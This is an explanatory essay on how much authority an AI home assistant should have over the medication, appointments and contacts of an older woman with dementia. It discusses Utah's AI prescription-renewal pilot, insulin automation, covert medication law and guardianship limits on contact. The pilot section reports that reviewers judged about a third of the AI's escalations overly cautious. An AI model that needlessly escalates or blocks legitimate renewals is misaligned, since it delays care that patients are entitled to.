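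At breakfast on Wednesday, the assistant shows her both dates and the reason for the check-up, and asks whether she would rather keep Monday or move to Thursday. She then says in her own words what she has chosen. If she can't follow the question that morning, the assistant asks again on Thursday and on Friday. Suppose, as an invented figure, that she can answer clearly on four mornings out of five. If one bad morning doesn't make the next more likely, the chance of three in a row is one in 125. But an infection could make several bad mornings likely, which is one reason to involve a named human if she still hasn't answered by Friday.

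If she chooses Thursday, the assistant sends her answer, rebooks the taxi within the limits she has set and puts the new time on the kitchen screen. If she chooses Monday, it tells the clinic that she wants to keep her appointment. If the clinic replies that Monday is no longer possible, the assistant should tell her and ask which other times would suit her, while the clinic holds the Thursday place so that she doesn't lose both.

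## Medication: reminding, dispensing, renewing and changing doses

Authority over medication needs finer divisions than authority over the calendar, because nobody can take back a tablet once the person has swallowed it. Software that manages someone's medication could have any of five powers: to remind the person that a dose is due, dispense it, record a refusal, renew the prescription, and change the dose. Dispensers often combine the first three. Licensed professionals have traditionally handled renewals and dose changes, but software is beginning to share those powers.

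### How England grades the same work for carers

England's former care inspectorate described three grades of help with medicines for people living at home, and many local policies still follow them:

- *General support*: the person stays responsible for their own medicines. A care worker may order and collect repeat prescriptions, open a stiff bottle when asked, or give an occasional reminder.
- *Administration*: the person can't take that responsibility. The worker selects the medicine, prepares the dose and gives it, with the person's consent.
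- *Specialised techniques*: the worker injects insulin, for example, or gives medicine through a feeding tube, after a health professional has trained them to do it.

General support and administration can look the same. A worker who opens a bottle because Maria asked is giving general support, while one who opens it because it is eight o'clock, and picks out the tablet, is administering medicine. A dispenser that releases a tablet at eight is much closer to administration, even if the family bought it as a reminder. However, it can't notice that Maria is drowsy or covered in bruises, as a worker handing her the tablet could.

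Under the English grades, a persistent need for reminders is a reason to reassess whether someone can still manage their own medicines. A machine can hide that need. The woman in Senette's study had a perfect medication log, but the log would look the same whether or not she needed the speaker. With Maria's agreement, an assistant could test this by occasionally delaying the reminder for a harmless vitamin and noting whether she remembers to take it on her own.

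In *Managing medicines for adults receiving social care in the community* (2017), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes England's clinical guidelines, advises care workers to consider waiting a short while before offering a declined medicine again, and to ask about possible reasons for the refusal, such as pain. They should also record the refusal and report it to whoever the care plan names.

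The table sets the five powers beside these duties. The last column is a proposal for someone at Maria's stage.

| Power | Care worker in England | Suggested level for Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | Occasionally, as general support | 1 |
| Dispense | Yes, as administration | 5, within the current prescription |
| Record a refusal | Yes, and report it as the care plan directs | 5 for the record; 3 for telling anyone, unless she agreed beforehand |
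| Renew a prescription | May order a repeat but not authorise it | 3, with a clinician's yes |
| Change a dose | No | 3, with a clinician's yes, except where a clinician has set a tested rule |

### Machines that change the dose

Diabetes is the main exception in the last row. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts future levels, and a pump worn on the body adjusts the insulin dose. Control-IQ, a widely used program, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is above 160 milligrams per decilitre, the program raises the background flow of insulin, and above 180 it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. It reduces the flow if the prediction is below 112.5 and stops it below 70. Wearers usually still have to tell the pump when they are about to eat, because a meal raises glucose faster than injected insulin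 can lower it.

This is level 5, within settings agreed with a clinician. It works because the sensor measures each dose's effect within hours, so the program can correct small errors before they grow.

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak et al., 2023) describes a study of 32 adults, average age 55, who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin injection. Finding the right dose normally takes weeks of small changes between appointments. Half the participants got a smart speaker with a voice assistant, which asked about their glucose readings and insulin use and told them what dose to inject next. The assistant determined each dose by applying a rule that the person's doctor had chosen in advance.

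After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people with the assistant had reached the target for morning glucose, compared with four of the 16 receiving ordinary care. The typical person with the assistant reached a stable dose in 15 days, while the typical person in the other group still had not reached one when the trial ended at 56 days. People with the assistant also took their insulin on 83 percent of days, compared with 50 percent in the other group. With groups this small, the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Part of it may come from being asked about insulin every day, regardless of the dosing rule.

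On the scale of authority, this assistant only advises, because the patient does the injecting, but in practice it sets the dose, since few people would question a number their doctor's system had just given them. It also relies on the patient to report her readings correctly, a source of error that a sensor avoids. If Maria misread 120 on her meter as 210, the assistant would correctly apply its rule to the wrong number and might raise a dose that she needed to keep or lower.

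The larger trials since then have tested pumps. Kudva and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, compared a pump system with people's usual insulin treatment in 319 adults over 13 weeks. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the system and 0.3 without it. The small French trial CLOSE AP+, which Reznik and colleagues reported in 2024, is closer to Maria's situation. It tested automated delivery in people with type 2 diabetes who depended on visiting nurses to manage their injections, and the pumps kept their glucose in the target range for more of the day. The system took over calculating doses, but somebody still had to refill the pump, change its tubing and deal with alarms.

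Few of Maria's eight medicines could follow this model. Nothing in her home measures how well donepezil works, and any benefit is hard to separate from her good and bad days. The newer blood thinners have no routine home test either, and the first sign of too high a dose may be bleeding. Warfarin, an older blood thinner, has a finger-prick test, and clinics have long used software that suggests doses for a clinician to approve. ADVOCATE, a US federal programme, is meant to produce AI agents that help manage heart disease. Until trials support the use of such agents, Maria's prescriber should decide any change to her dose.

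### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Renewal looks easier to automate than dosing, because the drug and the dose stay the same. In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI renew prescriptions. A state office temporarily suspended particular rules for Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video-consultation service. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids and most sedatives.

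The two sides signed their contract in October 2025. It is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and a renewal under it works like this:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
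3. It checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
4. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal for the patient's pharmacy or escalates.

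A case can reach a human in three ways. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI, can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The software must also escalate a case automatically if the case is too complex, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm.

Doctors check less as the pilot proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. This is level 3, except that a doctor gives approval instead of the patient. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the AI has issued it. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. The second and third phases are level 5.

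Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published in August, describes the second phase as a check of only 10 percent of cases. That matches neither the contract nor the state's April letter, which promises clinician review soon after the AI issues each prescription. The state has since changed the contract, but its published account of the changes, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doesn't mention a smaller sample. If 3 percent of the AI's renewals were unsound, 1,000 renewals would include 30 unsound ones. A full review could catch all 30, while a 10 percent sample would contain about three of them.

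The change the office does describe makes the pilot stricter. The company once needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to leave the first phase. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250, so allergy prescriptions filled without problems can't qualify the AI to renew blood thinners. The office must also approve each move between phases.

### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. The AI escalated the other 28 percent, and reviewers judged 31 percent of these escalations overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that comes to roughly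 the following:

| What happened | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal; first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal; only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal; neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated; doctor agreed that it should | 19 |
| AI escalated; doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called these results very reasonable. They are for a new system, but the 97 percent figure overstates how often doctors agreed with the AI, because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 66 approved cases and hesitated just as often, independently of the first, both doctors would have agreed with only about 83 percent of the recommendations.

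The counts, unlike the percentages, also show how many doubtful cases the AI caught. The first doctor wanted more information in about 26 cases out of 100. The AI escalated 19 of these and recommended renewal in the other six or seven, so by that doctor's standard it caught about three in four. In the missed cases, according to TechTarget, the doctor wanted things like confirmatory laboratory results. If the second doctors were right and only two of the missed cases were real misses, the AI caught about nine in ten.

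Doctors who worked for Doctronic made all of these judgments. They had reason to want the pilot to succeed, and people who review hundreds of sound renewals may start to approve them too readily. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a fall and the AI didn't ask about it properly, the reviewer would see nothing wrong in the record and agree. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, and that an outside evaluation has begun. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark, but doctors who all read the same record would miss the same omissions.

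The figures also don't cover what happened to patients. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The absence of incidents is weak evidence because the numbers are small. Even if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as one in 84. A doctor also approved every renewal first, so the record so far reflects the AI and the doctor together.

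Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated needlessly. That would spare up to nine patients in 100 an extra consultation. The system might then also approve some of the 19 cases it had been right to escalate, so anyone judging the new version should check both groups.

### The medical board's objection

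On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because somebody must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without this reassessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The board, which learned of the pilot after it had started, also objected that the state hadn't consulted it.

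The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials answered that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor approved every renewal. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals. Their reply is a sound defence of the first phase, but the pilot exists to find out whether the doctor can be removed, and the board objected mainly to renewals without a doctor's approval.

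A memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), dated 6 May, gives the state's better argument, which is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering doctor may look only briefly at each request in a queue, and a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill without a prescriber's authorisation. Holding the AI to the board's ideal would therefore ask more of it than of many humans. But the office also concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness. Surescripts can show that Maria collected a drug, but not that her kidney function has worsened or that a hospital told her to stop taking it.

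The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video consultation, without requiring either. It proposed much stricter rules for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Before every refill, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, a doctor would see the patient at about day 90, and laboratory results would have to be on file. The laboratory requirement seems inconsistent with the memo's statement that the drug list already excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring.

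The memo also covers Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals.

From outside Utah, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards. Whether the federal government should have a role is also unresolved. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. They consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

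The state now has a joint working group with the board and has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital. In July the company expected refills to be fully automated soon, but in August a doctor was still approving each one. The pilot's first 12-month term ran to October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the office.

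Utah has moved beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot begun in September in which an AI chooses a first prescription for acne. The pilot covers only creams and similar treatments for adults whose acne isn't severe, and doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients.

### Renewing donepezil

Doctronic's list includes donepezil, which Maria takes, and memantine, another drug for Alzheimer's disease, so the AI is allowed to renew drugs whose users mostly have trouble with memory. Yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract has no provision for patients who lack capacity or rely on a caregiver. It requires the patient to consent, read disclosures and answer the questions, but it doesn't require any check that they have understood. It also provides no way for a daughter with a power of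 attorney to take part openly, although it doesn't forbid her from doing so secretly.

Suppose Maria lived in Utah and asked for more donepezil, which can slow the heart and cause fainting. The AI asks about new symptoms. Maria fainted in the bathroom on Monday but has forgotten it, so she says she feels fine. Her answer conflicts with nothing else on file, so nothing triggers the automatic route. The patient's route depends on her sensing that something is wrong. That leaves the pharmacist, who may know her or may send the drug by courier without seeing her.

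If the daughter logs in instead of Maria, the identity check won't detect it, because it only confirms that the account is Maria's. The daughter may answer questions about the fainting better than Maria would, but she may be less able to say whether Maria still wants the drug.

Modest changes to the contract would help. The AI could ask at the start whether anyone helps the patient with medicines, record that person's name and legal authority, and put questions to both of them. Requests for donepezil or memantine could automatically go to a doctor, because a patient who has been prescribed either drug may give an incomplete account. This would be somewhat less convenient, but as long as the request goes in before Maria's tablets run out, a refill that arrives a day late because a doctor rang her is a smaller problem than another 90 days of a drug that makes her faint.

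### Refusal and hidden medicine

The steps above supply Maria with medicine, but whether she takes it is a separate decision. Under English law, an adult with mental capacity may refuse any treatment for a physical illness, for any reason or none, even if refusing may kill them. If the person can't make the decision, the Mental Capacity Act's best-interests test applies, and other people may sometimes arrange for them to have the medicine anyway.

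Care homes sometimes do this by crushing a tablet into jam or yoghurt without telling the person, which is called *covert medication*. *AG v BMBC* (2016) concerned a woman with dementia whose care home was giving her medicine this way. District Judge Bellamy, sitting in the Court of Protection, which handles disputes about people who lack capacity, treated it as a serious interference with her private life. He also held that it could contribute to depriving her of her liberty, since it is part of how staff control a resident. His guidance on covert medication amounts to this:

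- It is for exceptional circumstances, where someone lacks the capacity to understand the risk of not taking the medicine and is refusing it.
- Health professionals and the family must first make a best-interests decision together.
- If they disagree, somebody must apply to the court immediately.
- If they agree, staff must record the decision, with a plan for reviewing it, where anyone reading the person's file can easily find it.
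- Any change to the hidden medicine or the treatment should prompt a fresh review, and where the authorisation to keep the person in the home is a long one, regular reviews should take place, possibly every month.

A person's official representative, if there is one, should take part in these discussions.

Software alone can't meet the conditions for covert medication, because they require particular people to consult each other and take responsibility. It could keep the record and warn everyone when a review is due, but it should never begin covert medication or advise a relative on how to hide a tablet. A pharmacist also has to confirm that the tablet is safe to crush, since crushing some slow-release tablets delivers the whole dose at once.

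A dispenser can also be used to deceive someone about a drug without hiding it in food. If it releases a sedative and the voice says "Time for your vitamins", Maria takes the sedative without knowing it. The same is true if her daughter loads a new drug and switches off the announcement that would have named it. The assistant should always give the true name and purpose of a tablet when asked, and a family that wants an exception should have to go through the process Bellamy described.

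### The locked dispenser

A locked dispenser keeps medicine from someone who wants it. If Maria forgets she has taken her blood thinner and looks for another dose, the lock would stop her. Whether this is acceptable depends on her consent and her capacity to decide. If she agreed to the lock while she understood the reason for it, withholding a tablet follows her plan, though it still overrides what she wants at the time. If she has capacity and her daughter locks the box over her objection, the daughter has taken away Maria's property and her control over her treatment, and good intentions don't make that lawful. If Maria can't understand the danger of a double dose, a lock may be in her best interests, but only on the medicines that need it. Locking up eight drugs because one is dangerous would be excessive, especially if she can no longer reach her painkiller when her knee hurts.

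The lock also shouldn't be used to make Maria take her medication. Some dispensers sound an alarm until the user removes the dose. Maria will soon learn that she can stop the noise by tipping the tablets into the bin, and the log will record the dose as taken. She would then miss her treatment, and her doctor would be relying on a false record. It would be better for the dispenser to remind her a few times, then stop and record the dose as "not known". Nor should a family link the dispenser to the television or the door so that either works only after she takes her pills.

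### Maria pushes the pill away

When Maria refuses her evening blood thinner, she may not have understood the risk, so the AI system should not ignore the refusal. Calling her daughter at once, though, would treat an ordinary refusal as an emergency.

If the person refuses a dose, the assistant should ask why once, without arguing, because the answer affects what should happen next. If they say they have already taken it, the assistant should check the record before offering anything. If they say the medicine makes them bruise or that their stools have turned black, they may be bleeding, and a clinician needs to know that evening. If they say the tablet sticks in their throat, a pharmacist may be able to suggest another form. They may also simply be tired of taking pills.

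If nothing suggests bleeding, the assistant can tell her in a sentence what the tablet is for, wait a while, and offer it once more. The pharmacist should already have set the latest safe hour for a late dose, since this differs between blood thinners. The tablet on the table is also a hazard, because she could find it at midnight, take it, and take the next one at breakfast. The assistant should ask her to put the tablet in the dispenser's return tray, if it has one. It should never release two doses to make up for a missed one.

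Missing one tablet is rarely disastrous. Suppose she takes the blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat and would have a 5 percent chance of a stroke in a year without it (an invented figure). Her risk would be about one in 7,300 for a day without protection and about one in 240 for a month. A short gap could be far more dangerous for someone who has recently had a clot or has a mechanical heart valve. Her prescriber should therefore decide beforehand how many missed doses call for a phone call, which for some patients will be just one, and how soon to make it.

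If Maria can explain that stopping could cause a stroke and still refuses, the decision is hers. The assistant records her words, asks whether it may tell her doctor, and offers the tablet again at the next scheduled time. Her earlier agreement to share missed doses supports telling her doctor, but if she withdraws it with the same understanding, the assistant should respect that too. If she can't explain the risk in her own words, or has taken the tablet every evening for years and now refuses without giving a reason, the assistant should tell a clinician that the dose was missed, what she said, and when the next one is due. It should also tell Maria it is doing so.

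## Contacts: calls, visitors and who is told

An assistant passes on information about Maria when it tells a clinician that she refused a tablet, and it controls who can reach her when it sends a caller to voicemail. A family may want it to have only one of these powers. Maria's daughter, for example, could reasonably want it to block scammers without needing to know whom her mother calls.

Wrongly blocking a caller and wrongly disclosing information do different kinds of damage. Maria can unblock a number, and one missed call rarely matters, but a block that lasts for months can end a friendship. If the assistant tells Maria's daughter that Maria has asked about changing her will, the damage is immediate and the disclosure can't be undone.

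### Five levels for each power

| Level | Who reaches Maria | Who learns about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remind | Shows the caller's name and photograph | Reminds her that she meant to tell her doctor about a fall |
| 2. Advise | Warns her during a call that the caller sounds like a swindler | Suggests that she mention an odd payment to her daughter |
| 3. Act on approval | Asks a stranger's name and business, and connects the call if she says yes | Reads her a message for her doctor, and sends it if she says yes |
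| 4. Act unless stopped | Announces that it will send a persistent caller to voicemail, and does so unless she objects | Announces after a hard fall that it will call an ambulance, and calls unless she stops it |
| 5. Act and report | Turns away door-to-door sellers at the video doorbell, as she instructed, and tells her later | Sends her daughter a weekly summary that Maria has agreed to, and shows Maria a copy |

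Phones already do much of what the middle column describes. Google's Scam Detection on Pixel phones analyses calls live and warns the owner if the conversation resembles a known fraud. The owner has to switch it on, and it doesn't run on calls from saved contacts. Apple's and Google's software can ask unknown callers why they are calling, but the owner still decides whether to answer, so this is level 3. Google's version can also hang up on suspected robocalls before the phone rings, which is level 5. The RAZ phone's setting that rejects calls from anyone outside the contact list is also level 5, but the caregiver sets the limits on that phone.

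Fall detection on the Apple Watch works at level 4. If the wearer lies still for about a minute after a hard fall, the watch sounds an alarm, counts down 30 seconds and calls emergency services unless the wearer cancels. Level 4 makes sense here because Maria's silence after a fall is a sign that she needs help. It is risky for most other decisions, because her silence is weak evidence that she agrees.

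Some newer products let users choose who may be told about a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom the company may alert after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a problem. Tarre's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) explains that the feature covers serious self-harm and that the nominated adult must accept the invitation within a week. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults* reports that the chatbot first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests contacting that person directly.

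Maria's assistant could copy much of this, including the human check and the warning before anyone is told. But she may forget whom she nominated, or that she nominated anyone, so the assistant should remind her from time to time and let her change her choice.

The assistant also needs a rule for what to disclose. The guardianship bill in the Colorado General Assembly would let adults under guardianship keep a matter confidential unless others needed the information to obtain services, to prevent abuse, neglect or exploitation, or to change a court order. Under that rule, the assistant could report a fall that needs treatment, but not Maria's midnight phone calls just because her daughter was curious.

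### Why the law guards contact

Visitors and callers are often the people who notice that something is wrong. Someone who controls a dependent person's contact with them also controls who might witness abuse and who might help the person complain about it. Lawmakers have therefore been more cautious about contact than about most other parts of a dependent person's daily life. The Medicaid settings rule protects visits as well as schedules.

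Under section 20 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a court in England cannot give a deputy power "to prohibit a named person from having contact" with the person the deputy acts for. Only the court can make such an order, under section 17, and the Act's explanatory notes list this among the matters a court must always deal with. Section 44 of Ireland's capacity act, as published by the Law Reform Commission, contains the same rule for decision-making representatives.

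Section 20 of England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies to deputies but not to attorneys, whom the person chose. The Act's code of practice lists contact among the matters a welfare attorney may decide, but only when the person can't make that decision herself.

American law gives guardians slightly more discretion. Under the uniform act, a guardian without a court order may keep family and friends away for no more than seven days, and anyone else for no more than 60, according to the Uniform Law Commission's summary, *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017). Washington's version, in the State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.315 Notice of order of appointment*, specifies that the guardian needs good cause to believe that contact with a specified person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The restriction may last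 seven business days for a relative or someone the adult already knows socially, and 60 days for anyone else. Better Chancery's *GAP Act* (2019) reports the same periods for Mississippi, as does *Appendix A* (2022), a table of state visiting laws, for New Mexico.

States have changed the model in different ways:

- Washington has a second provision, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.335 Special limitations on guardian's power*. A guardian who sees an immediate need can restrict contact at once, but must ask a court for a protection order within 14 calendar days. The restriction can then stay until the court decides. The court may not forbid contact altogether unless limits on its time, place or manner are unlikely to protect the adult.
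- Maine has no fixed periods. Under the Maine Legislature's *§5-315. Special limitations on guardian's power*, the guardian must tell the adult immediately, orally and in writing, what the restriction is, how to reach the court and that she has a right to object. Other people entitled to notice must receive it within seven days.
- The Colorado General Assembly's bill would let a guardian restrict contact for good cause with no time limit. Yet the statement of rights that the court must give the adult mentions only court orders and protective orders, so she would not learn from it that her guardian could act alone.
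- California gives every adult the right to visits, mail and calls from whomever they choose, unless a court has specifically ordered otherwise, according to a list of state laws from the Oregon Legislature.

Even a court hearing may not bring out what the person wants. *Person Under Guardianship May Retain Right to Visitation*, a law firm's article, describes a Minnesota dispute over contact between a man named Gellerman and his friend Ms Banks, whose daughter was her guardian. Banks hired a lawyer, who filed her signed statement that she wanted to see Gellerman. By the time of the hearing the lawyer had withdrawn, and only Gellerman and the daughter took part. The court barred him from contact with either woman, and he appealed, arguing that Banks should choose her own friends.

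Deputies and guardians answer to a court, which can remove them. If lawmakers withhold a power even from them, or limit it by the week, anyone who gives that power to an unsupervised machine needs a strong argument. The person who sets the blocked list may have a grudge against Maria's friend, so it is not enough that the software has none.

Under the American uniform act, a court may not appoint a guardian if something less restrictive would meet the person's needs, and "technological assistance" counts as an example. A family could therefore avoid guardianship by buying a phone with a caregiver-controlled contact list. The caregiver could then block a friend for years, which a guardian could not do without going to court.

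### Fraud takes minutes

Speed is the best argument for letting software control some calls. A scammer who convinces Maria that a relative is in jail could have her reading out gift-card numbers within half an hour, before any court, guardian or daughter knows about the call. The FBI reports an average loss of more than $38,000 per older victim. A few very large losses may raise that average well above what a typical victim loses, but a much smaller loss could still take most of Maria's savings.

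The argument also depends on how often the software is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maria gets 400 calls a year from unfamiliar numbers and 40 of them are fraudulent. A screener that stops 95 percent of the fraudulent calls and 5 percent of the genuine ones will stop 38 fraudulent calls and 18 genuine ones. About one in three of the calls it stops will be from a genuine caller, such as a new neighbour or a hospital. That would be a serious drawback if the software hung up on them. If it asks each caller for a name and a reason instead, the neighbour loses ten seconds and most robocalls still don't get through.

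This reasoning applies to strangers. Maria's friend has called hundreds of times, so her next call is very unlikely to be a stranger's fraud. A swindler might fake the friend's number or voice, but the assistant can check by hanging up and calling the number it has saved. People do steal from friends and relatives, but that kind of theft more often develops over weeks, which leaves time for a human to investigate. The uniform act similarly lets a guardian keep strangers away for much longer than friends.

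When the worry is money, delaying the payment is usually better than cutting off the caller. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, allows a firm that reasonably suspects someone of exploiting a customer aged 65 or over to hold a payment for up to 15 business days while it investigates. Maria could agree to a similar delay on large transfers and still talk to whomever she likes.

### What older people and caregivers accept

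Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked people where they would draw such lines. The team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. Most participants came from senior centres in low-income areas. In sessions of about an hour, a researcher read out short illustrated stories about an agent in the home and asked what it should have done. Pilot participants with memory problems had disliked the words "AI" and "agent", so the final stories called it a "bot".

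In one story, the bot reports an older adult's overspending to their spouse. A healthy man of 71 thought the bot had done the right thing, because all the money might otherwise have gone. Another healthy man, aged 68, wanted the bot kept out of people's finances entirely. A woman of 84 would personally ask a friend to repay a loan before involving a bot. The healthy group generally wanted a tool that stayed in the background and did as they told it. A woman of 80 trusted the bot's objectivity more than that of "a son who might be trying to take away your freedom".

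People with memory problems accepted more disclosure, within limits. A 69-year-old man said his children would need to know if he often made mistakes like the overspending in the story. A 71-year-old woman worried that her children would question the bot about her driving and that it would "rat you out". Many in this group also wanted the bot to speak up for them when they no longer could, and a 70-year-old woman wanted it written into her legal documents.

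Caregivers wanted control of the bot, and some wanted to decide which relatives it told. A 20-year-old man who cares for his mother thought it acceptable for a bot to tell a daughter that her parent hadn't bathed for days. He said this was "kind of a breach" but could help. He was much less comfortable with a bot that might report his own words to the police. Given this difference, it may help families to ask whether they would accept the same report about themselves.

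A 73-year-old woman described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed the friend's will without consulting her. The friend was afraid that her son would stop loving her if she objected. The woman thought a bot could take her friend's side without anyone suspecting it of wanting the money, and Chang and colleagues found that most participants made a similar assumption. That assumption holds only if the son doesn't control the bot. The older adults wanted an advocate and the caregivers wanted the final say, and the study doesn't resolve this conflict.

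Another story showed a bot locking the front door as Felix, who had wandered off before, tried to leave while his wife was out shopping. Chang and colleagues report no reactions to it, so we can't tell from the study whether people would accept the lock. English law treats restricting someone's movement as restraint even if the person doesn't resist. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a deputy would need express authority from the court and a reasonable belief that Felix lacked capacity in the matter and that the lock was necessary to prevent harm. The lock would also have to be proportionate. A locked door could trap him in a fire, so a message to his wife or a neighbour would be a better first step.

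The participants were reacting to drawings, and people may behave differently with a real system in the house. All the participants were in the United States. The two groups were also not clearly distinct, since seven of the 16 "healthy" adults said they had memory problems, and only one person in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The pairs were interviewed together, and a woman who fears her husband's control is unlikely to say so in front of him.

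### Isolation by settings

California's elder abuse law counts isolation as abuse. Isolation includes deliberately preventing an older person from receiving mail or phone calls. It also includes falsely telling a caller or visitor that the person is out or doesn't want to talk, against that person's wishes, in order to keep them apart. The law exempts responses to a reasonably perceived danger to property or safety, which would cover most scam screening.

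A relative used to have to be in the house to keep a dependent person from her friends. With an AI assistant managing Maria's contacts, her daughter could block a friend's number, delete Maria's reminder to ring the friend, and have the software tell visitors that Maria is resting. Each change takes a few seconds. Maria would notice only that her friend no longer rings, and she might conclude that the friend had lost interest. The effect on Maria would be the same even if her daughter sincerely believed she was protecting her.

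Designers can make this harder without judging anyone's motives. The assistant should never lie about where Maria is or what she wants. She should be able to ask who has tried to reach her and get a complete answer, including blocked callers. Maine's notice rule would also work well here. Whenever somebody restricts a contact, the assistant would tell Maria what has changed and how to object. Since she may forget, it should repeat the notice while the block lasts.

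Software can watch for a drop in contacts. If Maria spoke to nine people in March and two in June, somebody should find out why, and the software should warn someone besides the person who controls the settings. The cause may be innocent, such as a holiday or a broken hearing aid. Counting calls is a reasonable place to start because it reveals much less about her than recording them would.

### When the assistant becomes her main company

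Maria could become isolated even if nobody is blocked from contacting her. The woman in Senette's study usually talked with her speaker 20 or more times a day and was fond of it. These conversations may be a real pleasure, especially when no friend is awake. The danger is that relatives visit less often because they see a contented woman with someone to talk to.

In a four-week trial with 981 adults from the general public, published by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This gives some reason for concern, though participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. An assistant can also free up time for human company. A 76-year-old caregiver told Chang and colleagues that with affordable help with paperwork and similar chores, she and her husband could go to the movies.

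Families should count Maria's conversations with people separately from her conversations with the assistant. When she says she is bored, the assistant might offer to ring her friend before it offers to chat. A company that earns more when she talks to its product has a reason to make that product her favourite companion, so it should not choose which of her callers to turn away.

### Maria's friend

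The daughter has added the friend's number to the blocked list without telling Maria, and now the friend is ringing. The assistant should put the call through. Maria's wishes are fairly clear, and nobody has shown that she can't decide whom to talk to. If she can, no power of attorney entitles her daughter to decide for her.

Ideally the assistant would have raised the problem when the daughter changed the list. It could have asked what harm she feared and whether her power of attorney covers contact. It could also have told her that the block would not start until Maria had heard about it. At breakfast it could then tell Maria that her daughter is worried about these calls and ask whether she wants to keep taking them. It should not tell the daughter when the friend rings or what they discuss unless Maria agrees.

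Suppose the daughter has a specific reason for concern, for example that the friend asked for Maria's bank card last week. Without blocking the friend, the assistant can tell Maria about the concern and offer to have someone she trusts join the next call, and the daughter can ask the bank for a new card and a delay on large payments.

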